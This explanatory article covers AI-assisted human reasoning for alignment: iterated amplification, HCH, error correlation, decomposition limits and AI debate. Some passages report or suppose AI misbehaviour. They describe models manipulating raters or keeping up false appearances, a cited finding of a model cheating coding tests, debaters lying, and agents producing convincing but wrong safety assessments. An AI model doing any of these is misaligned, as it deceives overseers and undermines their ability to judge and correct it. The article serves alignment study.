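# Amplifying human intelligence: as a design for safe AI and as an aid to human reasoning about alignment

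## Two uses of a system that amplifies human intelligence

In AI safety research, amplifying human intelligence means using AI systems to extend what a person can think through or judge. Such a system might split a hard question into smaller ones and give each to an AI assistant, have two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, or find and summarise scientific papers, as the research tool Elicit does. People build these systems for two purposes. Both address the alignment problem, the task of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want. Some propose the amplified system as a candidate safe AI, a powerful AI that they expect to be safe because of how they built and trained it. Others want a reasoning aid, a tool that helps people reach better conclusions about how to make AI safe but leaves the decisions to them.

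### When the work is beyond the judge

Training an AI system requires feedback on how well it is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that feedback can come from. A program can compute who won a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or check the system's label. They call tasks such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network "beyond human scale", because one person can neither do the work nor take in enough of it to tell whether a machine did it well. A system could in principle learn from the eventual results, such as economic growth after a policy change, but it would learn very slowly if each result took years to arrive.

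Developers often instead pick something measurable that usually goes along with what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. A system trained hard to get high ratings may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate the users who give the ratings. Something similar already happens in programming, where the stand-in is whether the code passes its tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default when given impossible coding tasks.

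Human judgement can fail because of biases in quick judgements and gaps in knowledge, as Irving and Askell (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. For example, deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice may take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. Other questions, like the best design for a transit system, take more computation than a person can manage. Irving and Askell also note that a system can mislead people without any intent to deceive, because a model that learned from human ratings might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people rate highly. Speed makes all of these problems worse, since an AI agent (a system that takes actions on its own) can work faster than anyone can review (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026).

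Much of AI safety research is itself hard to judge. Bowkis and colleagues worry about vague tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Not all vague tasks are like this, since people reliably spot buses in photographs even though nobody can write down a rule for doing so. Their example of systematic error is the aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without supporting evidence, until experiment and a better theory eventually corrected them. Safety researchers may get no such correction, because they cannot safely release a possibly dangerous system to see whether it does harm. They have to infer whether it is safe from indirect evidence such as honesty tests, and if they wrongly conclude that it is, it may do harm before anyone discovers the mistake.

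Amplification rests on the hope that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Irving and Askell describe a judge who can follow an argument she could never have come up with. If that holds for questions about AI safety, a person with the right help could judge work well beyond what she could do alone.

### One question, two uses

Suppose a laboratory has a new training method and wants to know whether it is safe. An amplified system splits the question among assistants. One lists the behaviour that the method rewards. Another looks for ways in which a badly behaved model could have passed the laboratory's tests anyway. A third estimates how far results from a small, deliberately misaligned model carry over to a large one, and a fourth checks whether the experiments in the method's favour all lean on the same assumption. The system then combines the answers into a verdict, with the reasoning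 attached. (The last two jobs are close to ones that Bowkis and colleagues single out as especially hard to check.)

When the system is used as a reasoning aid, its work ends once it gives that argument to a researcher. She reads it, decides that the fourth assistant overlooked a shared assumption, asks for more, and reaches her own conclusion about the method. An error in the system's answer can cause harm only if she misses it.

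Developers who use the same system as a candidate safe AI train it further. In iterated amplification, the best-known proposal of this kind, they train a single fast model to give directly the answers that the slow combination of person and assistants gave. Copies of the improved model then become the assistants, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, the developers trust the model to choose and run the training method itself, and perhaps to guard the computers on which its successor will run. Nobody reads an argument for each decision, and the model may not produce one. In the version that Christiano and colleagues describe, splitting questions into subquestions is only a way to produce training data, and the finished model may reach its answers in a completely different way.

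The developers of a candidate safe AI need a guarantee that it will behave acceptably in situations nobody tested, including situations where it has more power than it ever had in training. A good record on questions that people could check is some evidence for this, but the cases that matter most are the ones that people could not check. The builders of a reasoning aid instead need researchers to reach the right conclusion more often with the aid than without it. Experimenters can test this on people, at least with questions whose answers the experimenters already know. The aid may make many mistakes and still pass the test, as long as its users catch enough of them.

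This standard is harder to meet than it sounds. Irving and Askell expect debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, to help a strong judge reason better, but they think it may make a strongly biased judge more biased. They also suspect, from intuition only, that debate fails when the judge's ability is below some threshold. Bowkis and colleagues describe a possible failure in safety research, in which AI agents produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment and people release a dangerous system because of it. In the example, the researcher would approve an unsafe method with more confidence than she would have had alone, so leaving the decision to her would not protect anyone.

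One system can serve both purposes. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, lists helping with future alignment research as one way a safe and powerful AI could reduce the danger from other AIs. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith uses the title phrase to mean directing the labour of the most capable AI systems towards safety. This category is broader still, because it includes systems that do the research themselves as well as those that help a person think.

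A proposal that sounds like a reasoning aid can also depend on claims about safety. The forum post *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* proposes training a language model to predict what its user would have produced with more time, energy or resources. Part of the argument for it is that a model tied closely to human actions may be safer than one with an assistant's personality and goals. That is a claim about how the model will behave, so it needs the kind of support that a candidate safe AI needs. A system can also move from one use to the other without any change to its code. If a researcher stops reading the system's arguments and just accepts its verdicts, she is trusting it to decide, and nobody has shown that it deserves that trust.

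### Overseers, alignment and competitiveness

The term "overseer" recurs in arguments about both uses. It means the person, or the person with AI help, whose judgement supplies the training signal. The researcher in the example is an overseer if her verdicts are used to train a model, but not if she only reads the system's argument and makes a decision.

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI work that an unaided person cannot judge. The term's meaning has shifted a little. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs, so the concern moves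 from a shortage of human time to a shortage of human ability. The paper's example is medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any single clinician, but also a great deal of outdated and debunked material. The question is whether a group of people with no medical training could get only sound advice from it without consulting a doctor or a textbook.

The essay *High-level hopes for AI alignment* gives the example of an eight-year-old who must hire someone to run a company. The child cannot assess the candidates, but if they criticise one another, the child may only need to check some basic facts to see who is best. How often this works with real judges and AI systems is an empirical question, and the leading companies apparently do not rely on it much yet. *Comprehension Audits* reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a frontier laboratory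 using such a protocol in production.

Hubinger judges every proposal for safe AI on outer alignment, inner alignment and two kinds of competitiveness. A proposal is outer aligned if developers would like a model that really was trying to do what training rewards. Suppose training rewards the model whenever the researcher approves of its safety verdict. A model that pursued her approval perfectly would write whatever persuaded her, so the objective is bad even if training goes smoothly.

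Inner alignment concerns the goal a trained model actually pursues, which may differ from the rewarded goal but score just as well in training. Suppose the reward goes only to correct verdicts, but the laboratory's senior staff already held the correct view in every training case. A model that learned to echo senior staff would get a perfect score. It would then give a wrong verdict whenever the staff were mistaken, which is when the laboratory needs its help.

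A safe method is competitive if developers could practically use it and people would want what it produces. Hubinger calls the first condition training competitiveness. A method meets it if a developer with a reasonable lead over its rivals could adopt the method without losing that lead. A method that required experts to answer millions of questions by hand would probably fail. The second condition, performance competitiveness, concerns the finished system. If customers want AI that writes software, and the safe system gives excellent advice but cannot write software, they will buy an unsafe system that can. Hubinger includes these tests because doing nothing is also quite safe but does not reduce the danger from other developers' AI.

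A candidate safe AI has to do well on all of this. Competitiveness in particular is easier for a reasoning aid, which only has to be worth a researcher's time and does not have to replace any commercial product.

### Where the term comes from

The idea of an intelligence amplifier is older than most AI research. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) compares it to the steam engine, which lets a factory workman whose muscles supply about a tenth of a horsepower command a thousand. Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and self-regulation in machines and animals), calculated that a thinker with an amplifier of the same ratio would have an IQ of a million. He took intelligence to be the ability to select the right answer from many possible ones, and argued that selection can be amplified in two stages. For example, a man chooses between two plumbers, a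 selection of one bit (the information in a single yes or no). That choice leads his secretary to find the plumber's number among 50,000 others in the directory, a much larger selection of 15.6 bits.

Ashby wanted to apply this to society. People would state the conditions they wanted, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year, and the machine would reject arrangements until it found one that met them. This is close to a candidate design for safe AI, but it has an outer alignment problem that Ashby did not dwell on. The machine would accept any arrangement that met the three conditions, even if people hated everything else about it.

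Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, took up the term in 1962 and meant something nearer to a reasoning aid. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he credits the term to Ashby and recalls that his own project at first rejected it, because the aim was to help people apply their existing intelligence to problems, not to raise their native intelligence. He came to accept the term by taking the amplified intelligence to belong to the whole system of a trained person with their language, methods and tools. In his account, tools break a large problem into steps small enough for a person to take. To show how much tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it, which was slower, less precise and tiring. A year later, in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) made a person's comprehension central to the definition,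 alongside problem solving, whereas Ashby's machine did not require a person to comprehend the problem.

The phrase has since also come to mean raising people's own intelligence biologically, for example by genetic engineering. People worried about AI have argued over this approach for more than a decade. Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, defends it as a way to lower the risk that AI destroys humanity. He argues that nobody yet knows how to align a very powerful AI or how to stop others from building one, and that a problem that allows only one attempt calls for careful thought more than trial and error, so more brainpower should help good outcomes more than bad ones. The main objection is that many of the additional clever people would build dangerous AI. Benson-Tilsen replies that a society that encourages its cleverest people to do such work already has a grave problem,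 and that solving it may also take more brainpower. He may be right, but his reply doesn't show that the solution would arrive before the dangerous AI. From here on, "amplification" refers to AI systems that extend human thought, not to biological enhancement.

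## How iterated amplification works

Paul Christiano developed iterated amplification and tested it at OpenAI in 2018. It is the clearest example of a procedure that can produce either a reasoning aid or a candidate safe AI, depending on when the developers stop.

### The training loop

A person, H, receives a question that is too hard for her. She splits it into smaller questions, sends each to a copy of the current model, reads the replies and writes an answer. Developers collect many of these answers and train a new model to produce them directly from the original questions. The new model then replaces the old one as H's assistant, and she can take on harder questions. If M(n) is the model after n rounds, each round computes

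M(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, M(n))).

Amplify(H, M(n)) is the team of H and her copies of the model. The team is slow because H has to think of sub-questions and wait for replies. Distill is the training step.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the example of defending a computer network. The human, H, might split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact. H then splits each of these again, until the tasks are as small as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. A person can do that, so training starts with these small tasks. Once the model can handle them, H uses it to answer slightly larger questions, and those answers become the next round's training data.

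At first the model is untrained and its replies are useless. H ignores them and answers what she can by herself, and the model learns those easy answers. From then on it learns from a team slightly better than itself, and the team improves whenever the model does.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* explains that the program had a network that guessed good moves and a slow search that used those guesses to look ahead, taking 1,600 steps for each move. Training taught the network to predict which move the search would choose. As the network improved, the search became stronger, which gave the network better moves to predict.

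Unlike a game of Go, a network-security plan or a transit design has no winner to show which choices were good. In iterated amplification, the only standard for a good answer is how H splits questions and combines the replies. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two transit systems. H asks about cost, usefulness and risk, and someone then has to decide how much extra cost a more useful system is worth. They hope the model will learn H's values from such decisions while it learns the facts, so that nobody has to write the values down as a formula.

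### HCH, the ideal limit

Suppose every training step worked perfectly, so each new model gave exactly the same answers as the team it learned from. M(1) would answer as H does alone. M(2) would answer as H does when her assistants are copies of herself working alone. If H always asks three sub-questions, M(2) would stand in for an imaginary team of four people, M(3) for 13, M(4) for 40, M(5) for 121 and M(30) for about 100 trillion. H would never do more than one person's share of the work on any question.

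Christiano calls the limit of this process HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH is deliberately defined in terms of itself, as a machine that answers any question the way H would if she could put questions to HCH. One can picture it as an endless tree of copies of H, each with perhaps fifteen minutes to think and able to pass sub-questions to further copies.

Nobody can build HCH, but it gives the scheme a definite target. Christiano proposed it as a precise definition of what a person would conclude if she could think for far longer than anyone can, and he conceded that it has many problems. HCH also separates two questions about whether the scheme works. The first is whether HCH would give good answers at all, which depends on people and on the structure of problems. The second is whether real training produces a model that answers as HCH would, including whether distillation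 preserves H's good intentions.

A copy of H deep in the HCH tree sees a sub-question but doesn't know why it was asked unless the copy above wrote down the reason. She may get questions far from anything she knows, and some could mislead her. A cautious H would refuse questions that looked odd, which would make the tree safer but limit what it can work out.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five small computational tasks. In each, the model received a set of facts and answered questions about them. One task used a shuffling rule that sends each of 64 items to a new position, and asked where an item ends up after the rule is applied many times. This question can be split into smaller ones. For example, finding where an item is after 40 applications can be split into finding where it is after 20, then finding where an item that starts there ends up after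 20 more.

The other tasks split in comparable ways:

- tracing the value of a variable through 64 assignments
- adding up a function over all inputs that match a pattern
- finding the shortest route between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links
- finding the label attached to the cluster that contains a given point

A hand-written program played H and split every question, with no person involved. To use this program as little as possible, the researchers trained a second model to imitate how it split questions and combined answers, and they used the imitation to generate the main model's training data. When a sub-question was elementary, such as where a single application of the rule sends an item, the system looked up the correct answer instead of asking the model. Training began with problems of size 8, and the size increased whenever the model reached 85% accuracy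 on its current training data, up to a maximum of 64.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model by ordinary supervised learning, giving it the correct answer to every question. The amplified version learned all five tasks without seeing those answers. It learned modestly more slowly at worst, and used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, depending on the task, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. The aim was to match supervised learning, because the method is for problems where nobody has correct answers to give.

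The accuracy figures also show how the loop passes errors along. The model was always less accurate than the team it was imitating. The team was slightly less accurate on questions of a given depth than the model was on questions one level shallower, because it needed several correct replies to get one answer right. These losses stayed small, although a system that learns from its own earlier output could easily have drifted into nonsense.

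The experiments did not test the main assumption. The researchers knew the right way to split each question before they began, and the program that did the splitting made none of the mistakes a person might, such as misunderstanding a question or forgetting a detail. Every answer was either right or wrong, so H had no values to pass on. Christiano and colleagues say that the results do not bear on whether people can split interesting real problems, or on whether a model could learn the messy ways people would do it.

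They also point out that the training questions have to include every sub-question that will come up. This was easy to arrange in the toy tasks. For something like network security, the designers would have to work out in advance what a good analyst might ask.

### What researchers have tried with language models

*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) proposed moving on to less artificial problems. One project would test whether a model that learns to split up high-school mathematics problems does better than one trained on the answers. Another would apply iterated amplification to neural networks that learn to run computer programs.

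In a larger test at OpenAI, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A simple program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised batches of those summaries, and repeated this until it had a summary of the whole book. At each step, people wrote sample summaries and chose between pairs of the model's attempts, looking only at the text the model had been given, so they could supervise the final summary without reading the novel. The researchers estimate that each piece of training data would have cost over 50 times as much if people had read whole books.

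They tested the system on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model could not have seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. A little over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, scores that human summaries sometimes got too. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like a list of events.

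Ratings for whole books were also well below those for any of the separate steps. Wu and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in the lower summaries carrying over into the higher ones. Training on the full tree was no better than training on its first branch alone, and the last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

This is close to iterated amplification, but the program split every book in the same way, rather than letting people decide how to split the task. The researchers also left out the final distillation, which would have trained one model to summarize a whole book directly. That model would have had to read the book all at once, and GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words).

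Later work mostly still splits questions into sub-questions, but without a person involved. The *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes least-to-most prompting, in which a language model lists sub-questions and then answers them in order, with the earlier answers in its context. This resembles the amplification step, except that the model takes H's role and no training follows. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model learns to write sub-questions that guide another model's reasoning. The second model must end with a single final answer, which suits problems that a program can grade.

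The terms have also changed in meaning. In *SAGE-32B* (2026), "Distillation and Amplification" refers to a pipeline in which a smaller model learns from five million examples of a larger one, DeepSeek, using software tools. No person coordinates copies of the student, so whatever standards it acquires come from DeepSeek. Results like these may show that splitting problems makes models more capable, but they are not evidence that a model can learn a person's judgement on questions whose answers nobody can check, which a candidate safe AI built by iterated amplification would need to do.

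### How errors add up, and when voting helps

A conclusion that depends on many answers can be unreliable even if each answer is very likely to be right. The team of 121 has three sub-questions per question and four levels below the original one, which gives 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 answers. Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong even when the replies it depends on are right. The chance that all 121 are right is then 0.99 to the power of 121, or about 30%. The final answer will be right more often than that, since some mistakes do not matter and H may notice others.

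An old remedy is to ask three copies and take the majority answer. William Evans and Leonard Schulman (2003) give the formula, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann's work on building reliable computers from unreliable parts. If each copy is wrong with probability a, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability a³ + 3a²(1 − a). With a at 1%, that is about 0.03%. The chance that all 121 answers are right rises to about 96%, but this takes 363 calls to the model.

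The vote has to happen at every step. If the team instead built three whole trees and voted only on their final answers, each tree would have a 30% chance of being free of mistakes, and at least two of the three would be only about 21% of the time, which is worse than using one tree.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting at every step to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Each call gave a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, the position, the previous move and the strategy, and the model had to return one move and the new position. The system repeated the call for each step until one answer was three votes ahead.

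If each vote is right with probability p, all wrong votes go to the same answer, and voting continues until one answer leads by k votes, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). In the tree of 121, requiring a lead of two votes would get all 121 answers right about 99% of the time.

The system made no mistakes in over a million moves. It threw away any reply that was too long or in the wrong format, because these were signs of faulty reasoning. Roughly one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter replies.

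Both calculations assume that the copies make mistakes independently. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running 10,000 random moves twice, and no move went wrong both times. In the full puzzle, some moves went wrong repeatedly, more often than expected by chance, and discarding the confused replies prevented some of these repeated errors. One move needed 18 rounds of voting. Most of the errors, though, were slips on an easy task, where a second try usually succeeds.

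If a copy is wrong because it misunderstands the subject, the other copies will misunderstand it too. The table again shows the tree of 121 with a 1% error rate throughout, but here some of the errors affect every copy in the same way.

| Share of errors common to all copies | All 121 right, three votes per answer | All 121 right, unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 100% |
| One in ten | 86% | 89% |
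| Half | 54% | 55% |
| All | 30% | 30% |

When half the errors are shared, most of the benefit is lost and adding more votes hardly helps. The team is no more reliable with 363 calls than with 121 when all the errors are shared.

Language models seem to share many of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, but 87% is high. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to voting, since weaker models had votes too and nobody knows beforehand which model will be best.

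*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same pattern across many more models, especially among the accurate ones. In one set of tests, two related models from Meta gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Iterated amplification uses copies of a single model, which should be at least that similar. Distillation would then make the problem worse, because the next model would learn the shared mistake as the correct answer.

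Voting also works only if the copies' answers match. Two copies that solve a puzzle will give the same move, but two good safety assessments may have hardly a sentence in common. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one terrible one, and each copy picks one at random. Unless the copies can recognise a good answer, voting can't reduce the risk of choosing the terrible one below 1%.

So voting works best on routine steps. It helps least with the questions that worry Bowkis and colleagues, where an entire field may share a mistaken assumption.

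### Do hard problems split into pieces?

The arithmetic works only if a question can be split into parts that different assistants can answer separately. Alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks most hard problems can't be split this way, and that we can already see this in ordinary working life.

Wentworth gives the example of a business owner and a lawyer who draw up a contract together. The owner knows what she wants but not the law, and the lawyer knows the law but only roughly what she wants. He expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually produce a much better contract than the two of them. The same goes for a software designer who can program, compared with one who has to explain everything to an engineer. Businesses have long had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but they still have no general solution.

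A decision about one part of a task often depends on a detail of another, and nobody knows beforehand which details will matter. In engineering, the best fix for a faulty laser may be to change the software, or the team may discover that the customer never needed such precision. Someone who knows only about the laser will find neither solution. Good teams handle this by talking constantly until everyone understands much of everyone else's job. Iterated amplification is designed to work without this.

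Wentworth accepts that some work, such as assembly-line production, splits well. But a scheme meant to make powerful AI safe needs nearly all the important sub-problems to split, and a single one that doesn't can ruin the result. He also sees support for his view in the poor results the non-profit Ought got when people worked in relay on programming problems.

A small example of the problem occurred in the book experiment, when the model summarized a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues expect mystery novels to be harder still, because a detail that looks trivial in chapter two, and would be left out of its summary, may solve the crime in chapter thirty.

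This problem also arises in safety research. Suppose an assistant has to check whether all the experiments supporting a training method rely on the same assumption. If separate sub-assistants each summarise one experiment, they may all leave out the assumption, because it looks unremarkable in any single experiment.

One reply from defenders of the scheme is that companies are a poor comparison, because their staff compete for credit and promotion, while the copies of a model all have the same aim. Christiano and colleagues list this among the reasons why coordinating copies should be easier than managing people. Wentworth answers that most office workers are already honest people trying to help. He thinks the main difficulty is finding out what other people know and need, which remains difficult even when everyone agrees on the goal.

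Another reply is that a company has to train each employee to follow an elaborate procedure, while developers can teach it once to a model that fills every position. Wentworth grants that this argument has some force, but he wants to see it tested. He is less impressed by the size of the imaginary team, because in his experience large organisations work worse than small ones.

Christiano and colleagues also point out that each round has to meet only modest requirements. The copies can work one after another, so the task doesn't have to be one that people could do in parallel. The copies can also be inefficient, because even if ten of them together do only 10% better than one, the new model can still learn from them. The new model trains only on the team's answers, so it may learn to treat the problem as a whole.

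This last reply is the best of them, but a model that learns to see the whole problem still learns from answers the team assembled from pieces. If the team always misses the shared assumption, the training data contain no example of anyone finding it. If Wentworth's objection is right, the loop will work for a while and then stall once more copies no longer produce better answers. If H can't tell that this has happened, later rounds may only make the answers more polished, not more accurate.

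Developers could also use bigger pieces. A model that read the whole chapter would probably not have mistaken a dance for a marriage, and many models can now read far more at once than GPT-3 could. But H has to judge the answer to each piece. If an assistant reads a hundred experiments and reports that they share no assumption, she can check that only by reading them herself or by splitting the question again. The pieces must be large enough to keep the context and small enough for a person to check, and for some problems there may be no such size.

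The evidence so far is consistent with this. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle can be split perfectly, because choosing the next move requires only the position, the previous move and the strategy, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy themselves. Novels can be split fairly well, though readers notice what is lost. It is unknown how well alignment research can be split, but Wentworth's examples give some reason to expect that its hardest questions will split badly.

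### Stopping after amplification, or going on to distillation

Developers can stop the loop once H has her answer, which leaves them with a reasoning aid. It is slow because H has to take part in every question. If people filled all 121 places in the tree and each took fifteen minutes, one question would require about 30 hours of work. With a model in the lower places, H spends her own fifteen minutes plus the time she needs to read the replies.

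In return, she can see how the answer came about. Wu and colleagues note that someone with access to the tree of summaries can trace a doubtful statement back to its source passage, or use the lower summaries to write the final one herself. H can do the same with a safety assessment. If a question splits badly, she may notice that the answers are inconsistent and go back to the original material. The aid is useful even if she can split only some of her questions.

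If the developers go on to distillation, the new model answers immediately, without H. OpenAI describes the end product as a "totally automated system". It costs far less per question than the team did, so it has a better chance of competing with other AI systems. Developers can also run many copies of it or let it act on its own conclusions, and at that point it is a candidate safe AI. But people can no longer inspect a tree of sub-questions to see where an answer went wrong. H no longer checks the answers either, so the model may confidently repeat mistakes that H missed during training.

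Even if developers stop early in the last round, they still rely on distillation, because from the second round on H's assistants are distilled models and she has to trust every reply she doesn't check. Developers who want only a reasoning aid can start with an ordinary language model, which can already answer sub-questions, and skip distillation entirely. They still have to trust the language model's replies as far as H relies on them, but they don't have to show that repeated rounds of training preserved her intentions.

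## How debate works

In iterated amplification, H has to think of the sub-questions herself. If she doesn't think to ask whether the experiments share an assumption, nobody looks for one. Debate gives that job to an AI system rewarded for finding the weak point in another system's argument. Irving, Christiano and Amodei write in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that they came up with the idea while trying to understand amplification better.

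### The rules of the game

Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss. Training adjusts both systems to win as often as they can. Alice and Bob can be two copies of one model, so that neither is more capable.

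Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it is warm, until Alice points out that his passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice can't answer that, she loses. She would also lose if she switched to Hawaii, because Bob has already beaten her first answer. Her best strategy is therefore to start with the best destination she knows.

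The two debaters may give the same answer. Either may also argue that the question is too hard to settle, and the other can then win by settling it. A debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's statements. Competitive debaters lose marks for points they leave unanswered, but using that rule here would make the exchange as long as the whole argument.

The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues gained some intuition for this from an informal game about a photograph that the judge could not see. A liar who claims that a cat is a dog has to explain the cat's green eye. If he says it is a blade of grass, he has to explain why there is no green above or below it, and his opponent can check each new explanation. If lying is always harder in this way, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

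Irving and colleagues treat this as a claim to test and list ways it could fail. Judges may side with whatever they already believed. They may be unable to follow a technical debate as a whole, even if they could check each step. Training could also cycle, because two systems that have learned to be honest could lose the ability to expose lies and then be beaten by a version that starts lying again.

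### Why a short debate can settle a long argument

Suppose a judge wants to know how many prime numbers there are up to 1,048,576 (2 to the power of 20). The answer is 82,025, but to check it directly, the judge would have to test over a million numbers. Alice claims 82,026. The judge asks her to divide the total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and she says 43,390 and 38,636. Bob has counted the primes himself and says the second figure is wrong. Alice divides the upper half in the same way, and Bob again picks the half whose count is wrong. After 20 rounds one number remains, and Alice has made a false claim about it. The judge tests that number and Alice loses.

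This is a small version of an example from Irving and colleagues. The argument is a tree with about a million leaves, one for each number, and the debate follows a single path of 20 steps through it. An argument a thousand times larger would need only ten more steps. The path is good evidence about the rest of the tree because Bob chose it, and he would have taken a false branch if there had been one.

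The general result comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with any procedure that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Computer scientists use this as a rough definition of a manageable amount of work. On its own, the judge can answer the questions it can work out directly (the class P). If an AI system proposes solutions and the judge only has to check them, the judge can answer those in the class NP, which includes giant sudoku puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check.

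With an opponent in the game, the judge can also settle the claim that Alice has a move that works against every reply Bob could make. Each extra round adds another move and reply. If the number of rounds may grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

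The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy, and nobody expects real systems to reach all of PSPACE. But the theorem shows that a judge can in principle supervise work far beyond her own ability, as long as she can settle the last and smallest disagreement.

The judge may not have to read the whole path. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits (single yes-or-no symbols) that a judge must read. In their version, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then the value Alice gave for that step and the two values it depends on. For a computation of s elementary steps, this takes log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for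 a million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for essentially every question in PSPACE, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a question a million bits long would take around 20 queries, however complex it is. This is close to the minimum for any question of that length in which every bit matters. By their formula, a computation of a trillion steps on the same input would need at most 43. But the result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and they leave open whether it holds for debaters with limited computing power, or whether debates between real language models behave this way. Checking a bit also takes much less effort than making a human judgement, since a person may need several minutes to assess one step of a safety argument.

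### The image experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak for a worthwhile debate, so Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. One debater had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Both saw the whole picture and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, four or six in all. They could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. The judge, which saw only these pixels, was a neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few random pixels.

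In the main version, the liar had to name a false digit at the start, and the judge picked whichever of the two named digits looked more likely. In another version, which was harder for the honest side, the liar named no digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side wins, liar names a digit | Honest side wins, liar names nothing |
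|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The jump from 59.4% to 88.9% slightly overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge chose among ten digits when working alone but only two in the debate. In the last column, the judge still chose among all ten, and the honest debater won more often than the judge was right from random pixels alone, by 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six. The gap between the last two columns shows how much it helps to make the liar commit to one digit. With four pixels and no named digit, the honest debater won 68.4% of the games when it moved second but only 51.0% when it moved first.

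Small details of the rules can determine which lies work. Most successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest debater could not show an empty spot where an 8 would have had a line.

In this experiment, a search program chose each move by trying 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, so the results reflect something close to perfect play rather than learned debating skill. The debaters had seen more of the picture than the judge but were no better at reasoning. Later debates, judged by people or by weaker language models, are a better test of whether the method works on real questions.

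### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

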